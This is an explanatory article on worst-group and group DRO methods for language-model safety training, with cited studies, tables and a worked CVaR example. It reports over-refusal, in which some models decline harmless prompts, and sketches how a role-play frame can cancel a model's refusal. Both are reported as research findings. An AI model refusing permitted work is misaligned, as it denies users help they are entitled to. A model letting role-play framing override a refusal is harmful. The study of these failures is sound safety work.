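# Choosing the groups over which safety training should guarantee worst-case behavior

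## Average loss, worst-group loss and the choice of groups

Safety training is the stage in which developers teach a language model to decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. The developers collect prompts, pair each with a response they want (or with a judgment about which of two responses is better), and adjust the model to lower its average error over the whole collection. A model with a low average error can still fail often on some part of the collection, such as one language or one kind of harm. Worst-group training instead divides the data into groups and lowers the error of whichever group currently has the highest. Someone has to choose the groups, and the model's error can remain high on parts of the data that were not chosen as groups.

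### How developers train and score refusals

The most direct method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers write or generate refusals to harmful prompts and train the model to assign them a high probability. The loss, or measure of error, is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target text. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a current version in which the model produces its own refusals under steering, an intervention that pushes it toward refusing. A separate guard model checks that each response is a refusal, and developers then train the model with cross-entropy on the responses that pass. For harmless prompts, the procedure can penalize departures from how the model behaved before safety tuning.

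*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters: supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on chains of reasoning that justify a safety decision, and preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of a better and a worse response. The choice of method changed how the models computed a refusal internally. No method preserved general ability while making refusals both robust to damage in a few components and easy to correct with small edits.

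Refusals from this kind of training tend to be formulaic. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes them as a fixed apology followed by a statement of inability, and says they depend little on the prompt beyond a coarse signal of harmfulness. A harmful request in unfamiliar wording may lack that signal, and a harmless question about a drug or a weapon may carry it, so evaluators need a set of prompts of each kind.

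The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines to answer. A high rate is desirable on harmful prompts, but on harmless prompts it indicates over-refusal. A model that declined everything would score perfectly on the harmful set and be useless. Many studies instead report the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that draw a response the evaluator judges a failure. This does not always equal 100 percent minus the refusal rate, because a model can answer a harmful prompt safely without refusing, or open with a refusal and then give the requested help.

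Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open-weight models, without training any of them. Judge models classified each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that it answers unsafely. Across the 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1 percent of harmless prompts and complied unsafely with 0.3 percent of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.3 percent and complied unsafely with 29.7 percent. Airavata-7B, an Indian model, had high rates of both failures, at 40.7 and 11.7 percent. Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1 percent on both, so a model can avoid one failure without committing the other.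 The over-refusal figures are more reliable than the harmful compliance figures because the judges disagreed substantially about which responses were unsafe.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 10,000 harmful prompts in three languages and counts every answer other than a refusal as a failure.

| Group | Prompts | Refusal rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 99% | 90 |
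| French | 900 | 97% | 27 |
| Swahili | 100 | 40% | 60 |
| All | 10,000 | 98.2% | 177 |

A developer who saw only the bottom row would have little reason to suspect that the model helps with most harmful requests in Swahili.

The same arithmetic governs training. Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on example $i$, and $L_g(\theta)$ for the mean loss in group $g$, which holds $n_g$ of the $n$ examples. Average-loss training, which papers call empirical risk minimization or ERM, chooses $\theta$ to minimize

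$$L_{\text{avg}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta)=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta).$$

Each group counts in proportion to its size, so Swahili has a weight of 0.01. Repairing every Swahili failure would raise the overall refusal rate by 0.6 points, the same gain as lifting English from 99 to about 99.7 percent. When a change helps one group but harms another, average-loss training therefore tends to favor the larger group. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) called this outcome representation disparity, meaning a low average loss together with a high loss in some small group. They also showed how it can grow over time, as badly served users leave and the next round of training data contains fewer of them.

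Developers' published scores are often averages of this kind. OpenAI's *path to astra* (2026) gives one refusal rate for a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. The rate was 91.5 percent for Astra and 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report accompanying the release, pools 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, 94.67 percent of the model's responses to harmful prompts were harmless, and it refused none of the harmless prompts. The harmless response rate was almost two points below that of Claude Opus 5, and most of the difference came from one area, illegal substances. In child safety, the rate was 99.90 percent. Strict grading also explains part of the shortfall. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose and then explained how to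 inject more safely, and the graders counted such procedural detail against it.

### Worst-group loss and CVaR

The worst-group loss replaces the weighted average with a maximum:

$$L_{\text{worst}}(\theta)=\max_g L_g(\theta).$$

If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a refusal, the invented example has an average loss of 0.018 and a worst-group loss of 0.60. The worst-group loss would be the same with ten Swahili prompts or ten thousand if the model refused 40 percent of them.

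Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, lies between the average and the maximum. It is the mean loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\min_{t}\left\{t+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\ \ell_i(\theta)-t\bigr)\right\}.$$

Only examples with a loss above the threshold $t$ add to the sum. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR equals the average loss, and as $\alpha$ shrinks, CVaR approaches the loss on the single worst example. In the invented example, the worst 5 percent are 500 prompts, which include all 177 failures in every language, so CVaR is 177/500, or about 0.35. If we rank whole groups instead of individual examples, the worst tenth of the data is Swahili and French together, with 87 failures in 1,000 prompts and a CVaR of 0.087.

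CVaR over examples requires no group labels. Hashimoto and colleagues took a similar approach for the case where the groups are unknown. They minimized the highest mean loss that any reweighting of the data could produce within a fixed distance of the original, and proved that this quantity bounds the loss of every group above a minimum size. The bound can be loose, however. For a group that makes up a share $a$ of the data, they allow a chi-squared divergence of $(1/a-1)^2$, which is 9,801 for a group of 1 percent. The reweightings within that distance include many that no real population of users would resemble.

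### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used prior knowledge to narrow that set. In group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, the developer names the groups in advance, and the only reweightings that count are mixtures of those groups. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta),\qquad q_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g=1.$$

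For a fixed model the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so this is the worst-group loss in another form. The form matters because it suggests an algorithm. Training keeps one weight $q_g$ for each group and repeats four steps:

1. Measure the current loss $L_g$ of each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $\exp(\eta L_g)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
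4. Update the model by gradient descent, with each group's gradient multiplied by its weight.

With a step size of 1, three equally weighted groups with losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5 get multipliers of 1.11, 1.22 and 4.48. Dividing these by their sum gives new weights of about 0.16, 0.18 and 0.66, so the third group has about four times as much influence on the update as the first. If the losses stayed the same, a second round would bring the weights to about 0.05, 0.07 and 0.88. As the third group's loss falls, its weight grows more slowly, and it begins to shrink once other groups have higher losses.

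In practice the algorithm estimates losses from small random batches. Sagawa and colleagues found that gradual reweighting was more stable than an earlier method that jumped to the worst group at every step, and it added less than 5 percent to the running time. They proved that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps if the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley. A neural network's loss is not convex, so evidence that the algorithm works for language models has to come from experiments.

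Their own experiments used image and text classifiers. In the Waterbirds task, a network tells waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where most waterbirds appear against water. The groups are the four combinations of bird and background, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A network trained to minimize average loss classified 97.3 percent of test images correctly, but only 60.0 percent of those in the worst group. On CelebA, where the network identifies hair color in photographs of celebrities, the corresponding figures were 94.8 and 41.1 percent.

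Group DRO on its own left worst-group accuracy on CelebA at 41.1 percent. Both networks had fitted the training data almost perfectly, so the training loss was near zero in every group and group DRO had almost nothing to improve, even though the network still failed on new images. Group DRO needed regularization, such as a penalty on large parameters or an early end to training, to keep the network from memorizing its examples. After both methods were tuned, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7 percent under average-loss training to 91.4 percent under group DRO on Waterbirds, from 47.8 to 88.9 percent on CelebA, and from 66.4 to 77.7 percent on MultiNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Average accuracy fell by between 1.4 and 3.5 points. Group DRO also had higher worst-group accuracy than group-balanced sampling, which draws equally many examples from each group but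 still minimizes the mean loss. The difference was 3.4 points on Waterbirds, 5.6 on CelebA and 12.9 on MultiNLI.

A language model trained for many passes over a small set of refusals could well have the same problem. Its training loss would be low in every language, so the group weights would carry little information about where it fails on new prompts.

### What the guarantee covers

Suppose that a model has group losses $L_g$ and meets data made up of the named groups in any proportions $q_g$. Its mean loss is then

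$$\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)\ \le\ \max_g L_g(\theta),$$

since a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. In the invented example, Swahili could grow from 1 percent of the prompts to 90 percent, or to all of them, and the failure rate would be at most 60 percent. The developer does not need to predict the proportions. This is the whole of the guarantee, and it says nothing about how low the worst-group loss will turn out to be.

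The inequality does not guarantee that any particular subset of a group is safe. The 27 French failures could be all the requests about one drug, in which case the model would fail on every prompt in that subset while still refusing 97 percent of French prompts. Group DRO by language would not detect this and would keep raising the weight of Swahili. The inequality also gives no bound for data outside all the groups, such as prompts in Yoruba. A partition is misspecified if its groups do not match the subsets on which the model fails, and worst-group training can then upweight the wrong data.

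Even within the named groups, the inequality holds for new prompts only if the group losses are also measured on new prompts, whereas training measures them on old ones. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points between training and test images in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant, so that small groups received extra weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6 to 90.5 percent, and average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 percent. For refusals, the loss is also only a proxy for harm, because cross-entropy measures the probability of a target refusal rather than whether the model's actual response would help somebody do damage.

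### From classifiers to language models

Worst-group training moved into preference optimization in 2024, when Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied it to groups of people who want different answers. (Their abbreviation, GRPO, more often stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated method.) Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, ordinarily fits a reward model to people's comparisons of responses and then trains the language model to obtain high reward. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, its loss is

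$$\ell(\theta)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before training. $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected response to the preferred one, compared with the frozen copy.

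Ramesh and colleagues computed this loss separately for each group and minimized the largest, using a loop like the one in group DRO. They also added the group's identity to the prompt, so the model could learn different answers for different groups. The classifiers of Sagawa and colleagues did not take the group label as an input.

Their main test used Gemma-2B, a small open model, and survey questions on politics, religion, technology and other subjects. The groups were respondents in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions each. The preferred response was the most common answer in the country, and the rejected response was another option chosen at random. Instead of DPO, they used identity preference optimization, a closely related method. Over five runs, the worst-group version had a lower loss in the worst group than the ordinary version and ranked more response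 pairs correctly there. It gave extra weight to two groups that were already behind before preference training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so a group may do badly for reasons other than a small share of the data.

The experiment optimized worst-group performance on opinions and did not test refusals. Ramesh and colleagues noted that the groups could also be topics or tasks, such as helpful and harmful instances. They expected little advantage where groups are similar in size and difficulty, warned that improving the worst group's performance often lowers the average, and included a setting to adjust this tradeoff. Their method also requires the groups to be known. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) uses no groups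 and minimizes the worst DPO loss over all data distributions close to the training data. A developer who uses this method has to choose a measure of closeness and a radius instead of groups, and these are harder to relate to any particular set of users.

### Candidate partitions of safety data

A developer can partition safety data by the demographic group each prompt mentions, by category of harm, by language, or by dialect within a language. The developer can also group prompts by phrasing, with role-play requests in one group and plain questions in another, or by intent, which *Safety for Whom?* isolates by pairing harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic. A training procedure can also infer the groups, for instance by grouping prompts that are about equally difficult for the model. At the extreme, each prompt is its own group, and the worst-group loss is the highest loss on any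 single prompt.

Each of these rules would put the same prompt in a different group. A Swahili request for a drug recipe, written as a scene in a play, could count as Swahili, as illegal substances or as role-play, and two of those groups might have low average loss even if the model handles such requests badly. Crossing the partitions would give these requests their own group, but it would also create many more groups. The 16 policy areas and seven languages in Anthropic's evaluation already make 112 combinations, and 10,000 prompts spread evenly over them would give about 89 per combination.

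## One toxicity dataset divided in two ways

The choice of groups can determine how much worst-group training helps. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained the same text classifier on the same tweets and changed only the groups. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy about 22 points above average-loss training with one set of groups, but less than 2 points with the other.

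### Dialect groups with and without the label

The dataset contains about 100,000 tweets that annotators labeled as abusive, hateful, spam or normal. It has no information about dialect, so Zhou and colleagues used an automatic classifier to assign each tweet to one of four varieties of English.

| Variety of English | Normal | Abusive | Hateful | Spam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-aligned | 41,756 | 11,281 | 2,696 | 8,147 | 63,880 |
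| African American | 2,562 | 7,392 | 1,420 | 1,041 | 12,415 |
| Hispanic | 2,638 | 6,707 | 509 | 541 | 10,395 |
| Other | 6,895 | 1,770 | 340 | 4,301 | 13,306 |

In this dataset, abusive tweets outnumber normal ones by almost three to one in African American English, while normal tweets outnumber abusive ones by nearly four to one in White-aligned English. A classifier can therefore lower its average loss by treating markers of African American English as evidence of abuse. Such markers are shortcuts, surface features that a model uses in place of a text's meaning. A classifier that relies on them will mislabel many normal tweets in that dialect as abusive.

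The first partition has 16 groups, one for each combination of dialect and label. Zhou and colleagues call it clean because each group has only one dialect and one label. The second, which they call imperfect, has four groups, one for each dialect. A developer worried about dialect bias might well choose the second partition.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to output one of the four labels, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They pooled the clean groups that had fewer than 100 test tweets, then measured worst-group accuracy on the clean groups, whichever partition they had used in training. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across seeds for the worst group.

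| Training method | Clean: worst group | Clean: average | Imperfect: worst group | Imperfect: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (no groups) | 34.3 ± 1.8 | 79.7 | 34.3 ± 1.8 | 79.7 |
| Group-balanced sampling | 55.4 ± 4.7 | 72.0 | 26.1 ± 4.1 | 80.7 |
| Group DRO, gradual | 56.0 ± 1.7 | 70.1 | 35.2 ± 2.2 | 79.6 |
| Group DRO, greedy | 56.8 ± 2.9 | 70.5 | 36.2 ± 3.8 | 79.4 |
| Group-conditional DRO | 57.3 ± 2.7 | 70.3 | 48.4 ± 6.7 | 72.0 |

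The gradual version of group DRO is Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm. The greedy version minimizes CVaR over groups, giving extra weight to the groups with the highest losses until they make up a fixed share of the data. Group-conditional DRO is Zhou and colleagues' own method.

With the clean groups, all four methods that used group labels did much better than average-loss training, and the differences between them were smaller than the variation across seeds. They lowered average accuracy by 8 to 10 points, more than in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues.

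With the dialect groups, group DRO barely changed worst-group or average accuracy. Group-balanced sampling lowered worst-group accuracy, probably because drawing more African American English tweets also meant drawing more examples that link the dialect to abuse.

### Why the dialect groups failed

Zhou and colleagues explain the failure with a small example. Let $S$ be a feature such as the presence of a dialect marker, and let $Y$ be the label, with 1 for abusive and 0 for normal. $S$ carries no information about $Y$ in the overall population, but it does in the two equally sized groups that make up the training data. With 100 examples in each group, the counts are as follows.

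| | $S=0, Y=0$ | $S=0, Y=1$ | $S=1, Y=0$ | $S=1, Y=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Group 2 | 50 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Both | 75 | 25 | 25 | 75 |

The rule "predict that $Y$ equals $S$" is right for 150 of the 200 examples. To discourage it, training has to put more weight on the 50 exceptions. But the exceptions with $S=1$ and $Y=0$ all belong to group 2, which also contains 50 examples with $S=0$ and $Y=0$ that fit the rule. Raising the weight of group 2 therefore raises the weight of those 50 examples as well as the exceptions.

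No choice of group weights avoids this. If group 1 has weight $q$ and group 2 has weight $1-q$, then

$$P(Y=1\mid S=1)=q+\frac{1-q}{2}=\frac{1+q}{2},\qquad P(Y=1\mid S=0)=\frac{q}{2}.$$

The difference between the two probabilities is one half for every value of $q$. Group DRO can change how common abusive examples are overall, but $S$ remains just as informative about $Y$. If each combination of $S$ and $Y$ is a separate group, training can triple the weight of the two rare combinations. Each combination then counts as 75 examples, and $S$ no longer predicts $Y$.

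The same thing happens with the tweets. Multiplying the weight of the African American English tweets by four is equivalent to having 29,568 abusive tweets and 10,248 normal ones, still a ratio of almost three to one. With the clean partition, training can raise the weight of the 2,562 normal tweets alone.

Zhou and colleagues built imperfect partitions in the same way for two other tasks. For CelebA, the hair-color task, one group had no blond men and the other had no blond women. Group DRO reached 86.1 percent worst-group accuracy with clean groups but 43 to 46 percent with the imperfect ones, and average-loss training reached 40.1 percent. On MultiNLI, where negation words often accompany contradictions, the gradual version fell from 77.9 percent with clean groups to 69.7 percent with imperfect ones, slightly below the 70.8 percent of average-loss training. Both partitions were designed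 to make group reweighting fail, so the dialect partition is better evidence of the effect of an ordinary mistake.

### Reweighting examples inside a group

Group-conditional DRO keeps the group weights and adds a weight for each example within its group. At intervals during training, the algorithm sorts the examples in each group by loss. Those at the top of the list get a weight of $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is a constant below 1, and the rest get a weight equal to the group's share of the data. In a group with $n_g$ of the $n$ examples, the share with the higher weight is roughly

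$$\beta\,\frac{n-n_g}{n-\beta n_g},$$

which is larger for smaller groups. Zhou and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25 for the dialect partition. By this formula, about 23 percent of the African American English tweets get a weight of 4 and the others a weight of 0.12. For White-aligned English, about 11 percent get a weight of 4 and the others 0.64. If the classifier relies on dialect, normal tweets in African American English have high losses and rise to the top of their list, although no group label singles them out.

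With the dialect groups, this raised worst-group accuracy to 48.4 percent, about 12 points above greedy group DRO and 9 points below the same method with clean groups. The standard deviation was 6.7 points, so a single run could do little better than group DRO. Average accuracy fell by almost 8 points. On the imperfect partitions, the method's worst-group accuracy was 82.9 percent for CelebA and 75.3 percent for MultiNLI.

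Zhou and colleagues also tried groups that required no dialect labels. They converted each tweet into a vector that represents its meaning and sorted the vectors into eight clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points. With these clusters, the gradual version of group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 32.8 percent and the greedy version 34.5 percent, no better than average-loss training. Group-conditional DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 45.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, and an average accuracy of 70.7 percent.

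These results depend on more knowledge of the groups than the training procedure uses. In every condition, the researchers selected models by their worst-group accuracy on validation tweets divided into the clean groups. A developer who did not know the right groups could not do this and might well get a lower score. Giving extra weight to the highest losses inside a group is also risky, since some examples have high losses because an annotator mislabeled them.

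### How much failure a group average allows

Even the clean groups contain subsets that nobody has named. Suppose that a model fails on a share $L$ of a group, and that a subset making up a fraction $a$ of the group has failure rate $L_S$. The failures in the subset cannot exceed the failures in the whole group, so

$$L=aL_S+(1-a)L_{\text{rest}}\ \ge\ aL_S,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad L_S\le\min\!\left(1,\frac{L}{a}\right).$$

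A group with a failure rate of 5 percent can contain a tenth in which the model fails half the time, if all the failures fall in that tenth. To guarantee a rate of at most 5 percent in every possible tenth, a developer would have to bring the rate for the whole group down to 0.5 percent.

Normal tweets make up 21 percent of the African American English tweets. A classifier that misclassified all of these normal tweets and no others would have an error rate of 21 percent in that dialect and only 2.6 percent overall. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, average-loss training produced an overall error rate of about 20 percent, so a 21 percent error rate in one dialect would not have looked unusual.

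When each example is either a failure or a success, $\min(1, L/a)$ is also the CVaR of the group at level $a$. A developer can therefore lower the bound for all subsets of a given size by minimizing CVaR inside each group, which is close to what group-conditional DRO does. As with CVaR over a whole dataset, the protected subsets include arbitrary collections of hard examples.

### What can be wrong with a partition

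The dialect partition merged groups that Zhou and colleagues could have separated using the toxicity label that every tweet already had. Safety data usually come with a comparable label, harmful or harmless, and splitting each language group by that label only doubles the number of groups. Splitting by many attributes, however, soon makes the groups very small.

Correcting for an attribute that nobody recorded is harder. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, created such a case with CelebA. They kept the usual four groups, which cross hair color with gender, but included only blond men without glasses in the training set's blond-male group and only blond men with glasses in the test set's. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8 percent, compared with 89.3 percent on the ordinary data. No weighting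 of the training examples could have trained the network on blond men with glasses, because the training set contained none.

Errors in the group labels do less damage if they are random. In *BARACK*, Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) started with known group labels for 32 training and 32 validation images per group. They trained a network to predict the group of every other training image, then ran group DRO on the predictions. One task was to tell animals from vehicles, with ten kinds of animal and vehicle as the groups. The predictor assigned the correct group to only 67.9 percent of the images in its worst group, but the final classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 94.5 percent, compared with 88.4 percent for average-loss training and 97.0 percent for group DRO with all the true group labels. On CelebA, the corresponding accuracies were 83.8, 39.7 and 89.3 percent.

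To check that randomness was the explanation, Sohoni and colleagues randomly flipped true group labels to match their predictor's pattern of error rates. In most settings, group DRO did about as well with the flipped labels as with the predicted ones.

The errors in these experiments were also mild, because the predictor took each image's class as an input and could choose only among groups in that class. It might mistake a blond man for a blond woman, but never for a dark-haired man. When Sohoni and colleagues removed the class from the input, the final classifier's worst-group accuracy fell on every dataset, often by 10 points or more. On the animals-and-vehicles task, the predictor's worst-group accuracy fell by only 1 to 5 points, while the final classifier's fell by 8 to 11. A likely reason is that mixing classes within a group brings back the problem of the dialect partition.

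Small groups are also more sensitive to labeling errors. The bound in *BARACK* on the additional worst-group loss includes the predictor's error rate divided by the smallest group's share of the data. In the earlier example of 9,000 English, 900 French and 100 Swahili prompts, the failure rate in Swahili is 60 percent. If a language detector mistakes 5 percent of the English prompts for Swahili, the group labeled Swahili has 550 prompts, of which 450 are English. Its measured failure rate drops to about 12 percent, and most of the extra weight that group DRO assigns to it goes to English prompts.

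*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) avoids predicting individual group labels, partly to protect privacy. Its method considers every way of assigning the unlabeled examples to groups that roughly matches the known group sizes. It then minimizes the worst-group loss under the assignment that makes this loss highest. If the true assignment is among those considered, this highest loss is an upper bound on the true worst-group loss.

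The bound was too loose to help much. With group labels for about 10 percent of the data, accuracy in the smallest CelebA group was 49 percent, compared with 45 percent for average-loss training and 80 percent for group DRO with full labels. On Waterbirds the figures were 65, 60 and 83 percent. Lokhande and colleagues also assumed that labels were missing completely at random, which would be false if, for example, speakers of one dialect were less willing to say which dialect they speak.

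Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can remove from a group the very examples on which a model fails. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, studied this problem for fairness constraints, such as a requirement that a classifier give positive predictions at equal rates across groups. Their bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The argument applies equally to a failure rate. If $p_g$ is the distribution of the true group and $\hat p_g$ that of the group as labeled, then

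$$L_g\le \hat L_g+\mathrm{TV}(p_g,\hat p_g).$$

When the errors leave the size of the group unchanged, the distance is at most the share of its true members that are mislabeled. If the measured failure rate in Swahili is 5 percent and 10 percent of the Swahili prompts are mislabeled, the true rate could therefore be as high as 15 percent. This would happen if, for every hundred Swahili prompts, the detector replaced ten on which the model failed with ten in another language on which it succeeded. The detector could come close to doing so if it tended to classify Swahili mixed with English as English, and the model answered harmful requests mainly in that mixture.

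Wang and colleagues proposed two remedies. One enforces the constraint for every distribution within the given distance of the labeled group, which is safe but may be very conservative. The other requires a small dataset with both true and noisy labels, which the developer uses to estimate how often each noisy label corresponds to each true group. The noisy and true labels can describe different attributes, so country of residence could serve as a noisy label for the language people speak at home.

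### Correcting one shortcut and exposing another

A partition may also address one shortcut but leave others in place. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li and colleagues found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), Alavi derives a mechanism for this from a simplified linear model. The model adds a core signal, which reflects the meaning of the input, to several shortcuts, each of which favors the right answer in some groups and the wrong answer in others. The model's answer is correct if the total is above zero.

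The same mechanism could affect refusals. Suppose that a request's harmful meaning adds 2 points toward refusal, alarming vocabulary adds 1.5, and a role-play frame subtracts 3. A harmful role-play request with alarming words then scores $2+1.5-3=0.5$, and the model refuses. If developers train the model to ignore alarming vocabulary, perhaps to reduce over-refusal, the score falls to $-1$ and the model complies, because the vocabulary no longer offsets the role-play frame.

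Alavi proved that in this linear model, worst-group accuracy over all combinations of shortcuts never falls as training neutralizes more of them, although individual groups can get worse. Every group is correct once the core signal outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined. In the example, neutralizing the role-play frame alone is enough, since the core signal is 2 and the remaining shortcuts total 1.5. In simulated data, the predicted direction of change was right in 99.4 percent of 19,200 comparisons. Training used edits that randomize a shortcut while preserving the label, such as replacing the background of an image, rather than group DRO. When only half of the training examples were edited versions, 35 percent of the predicted declines occurred.

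Developers may not notice such a decline. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* dealt with known shortcuts, and the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that evaluations generally confirm only that a model avoids known shortcuts. A second survey, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), lists how several shortcuts interact in language models as a problem for future research.

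### Allowing for differences within groups

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to protect against changes inside a group without specifying which attribute changes. Jo and colleagues' method shifts the network's internal representation of each training example in the direction that raises the loss, within a radius set for each group. It then applies group DRO to the shifted examples. The radius is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, so the method allows for larger changes in smaller groups. On the CelebA data where blond men had glasses only in the test images, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.8 to 72.1 percent, and average accuracy fell from 92.4 to 91.3 percent. The method's worst-group accuracy was still 18.3 points below the 90.4 percent it reached on the ordinary data.

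This would probably not fix the problem with the dialect partition. Jo and colleagues define the distance between distributions so that changing a label makes it infinite, which keeps the proportion of labels in each group fixed. This restriction does not matter for their own groups, which have only one label each. In a group of African American English tweets, however, abusive tweets would still outnumber normal ones by almost three to one.

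Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, combined group DRO with protection against a similar shift in the input data. They predicted whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, using six groups that cross race with income, and changed the mix of education levels between training and testing. Over ten runs, their method's worst-group accuracy was 61 percent (standard deviation 6 points), compared with 56 percent (standard deviation 4 points) for group DRO alone. The same kind of protection without groups reached only 3 percent, below the 8 percent of average-loss training. Most of the improvement therefore came from having suitable groups, and allowing for change within them added a smaller and less certain amount.

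The experiment closest to safety training comes from *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026), which extends direct preference optimization. The method combines group weights with shifts in the representation of the prompt and an allowance for wrong preference labels. That allowance also discourages extreme confidence about any one pair of responses. Jian and Yang trained small language models on preferences derived from a dataset about emotions and formed six groups by K-means clustering.

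Jian and Yang measured how often Qwen2.5-0.5B ranked the preferred response higher after the proportions of the groups had changed. In the worst group, the model scored 76.2 percent with ordinary training, 76.8 with group weights alone, 80.4 with prompt shifts alone and 81.7 with the full method. Group weights on clusters had little effect, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment with tweets, and most of the improvement came from protecting each prompt against small changes. Jian and Yang did not test refusals or whether their clusters matched the subsets on which the models did worst.

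### From classifiers to refusals

The bound $L/a$ also applies to refusals, because it is only arithmetic. The argument about the two groups applies whenever the training data contain both requests to refuse and requests to answer. Suppose a developer adds 900 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in Swahili to mostly English data. A model that refused everything in Swahili would fail on only 10 percent of the Swahili prompts. If Swahili is a single group, raising its weight also raises the weight of the 900 examples that link the language to refusal. If harmless Swahili prompts have their own group, that group's failure rate is 100 percent, and group DRO will concentrate on it.

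This conflict does not arise if all the prompts in the partition are harmful, because the model should then refuse in every group. But worst-group training on harmful prompts alone does not protect against over-refusal.

It is less clear whether reweighting examples inside a group would help. For a classifier with four labels, a high loss means that the model gives the correct label a low probability. In supervised fine-tuning on refusals, the loss also depends on how the target refusal is worded. A prompt whose target refusal is phrased unusually could have a high loss even if the model would decline it in other words. A prompt that the model would answer could have a lower loss because its target refusal is short and formulaic. A developer could avoid this by sorting prompts by whether a judge model rates the actual responses as harmful, but none of these experiments tested that.

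## Safety on average and safety on every prompt

The finest possible partition puts every prompt in its own group, so a failure on one training prompt is never averaged with results from other prompts. Researchers have come closest to this partition in work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, where they disagree about whether to limit the average harm of a model's responses or the harm of each response.

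### Limiting the average cost

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators which response in each pair was more helpful and, separately, which was more harmful. The annotators also labeled each response safe or unsafe, where safe meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. *Safe RLHF* trained a reward model $R(x,y)$ on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model $C(x,y)$ on the harm judgments, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. Training pushes $C$ above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones.

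Dai and colleagues first wrote the goal as a constraint on every response:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x,y)\le 0\ \text{ for every prompt and response.}$$

Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this for every possible response, so they relaxed the constraint to $\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le 0$, with an optional safety margin. The algorithm maximizes $\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C]$, raising the multiplier $\lambda$ while the average cost is above zero and lowering it while the average is below.

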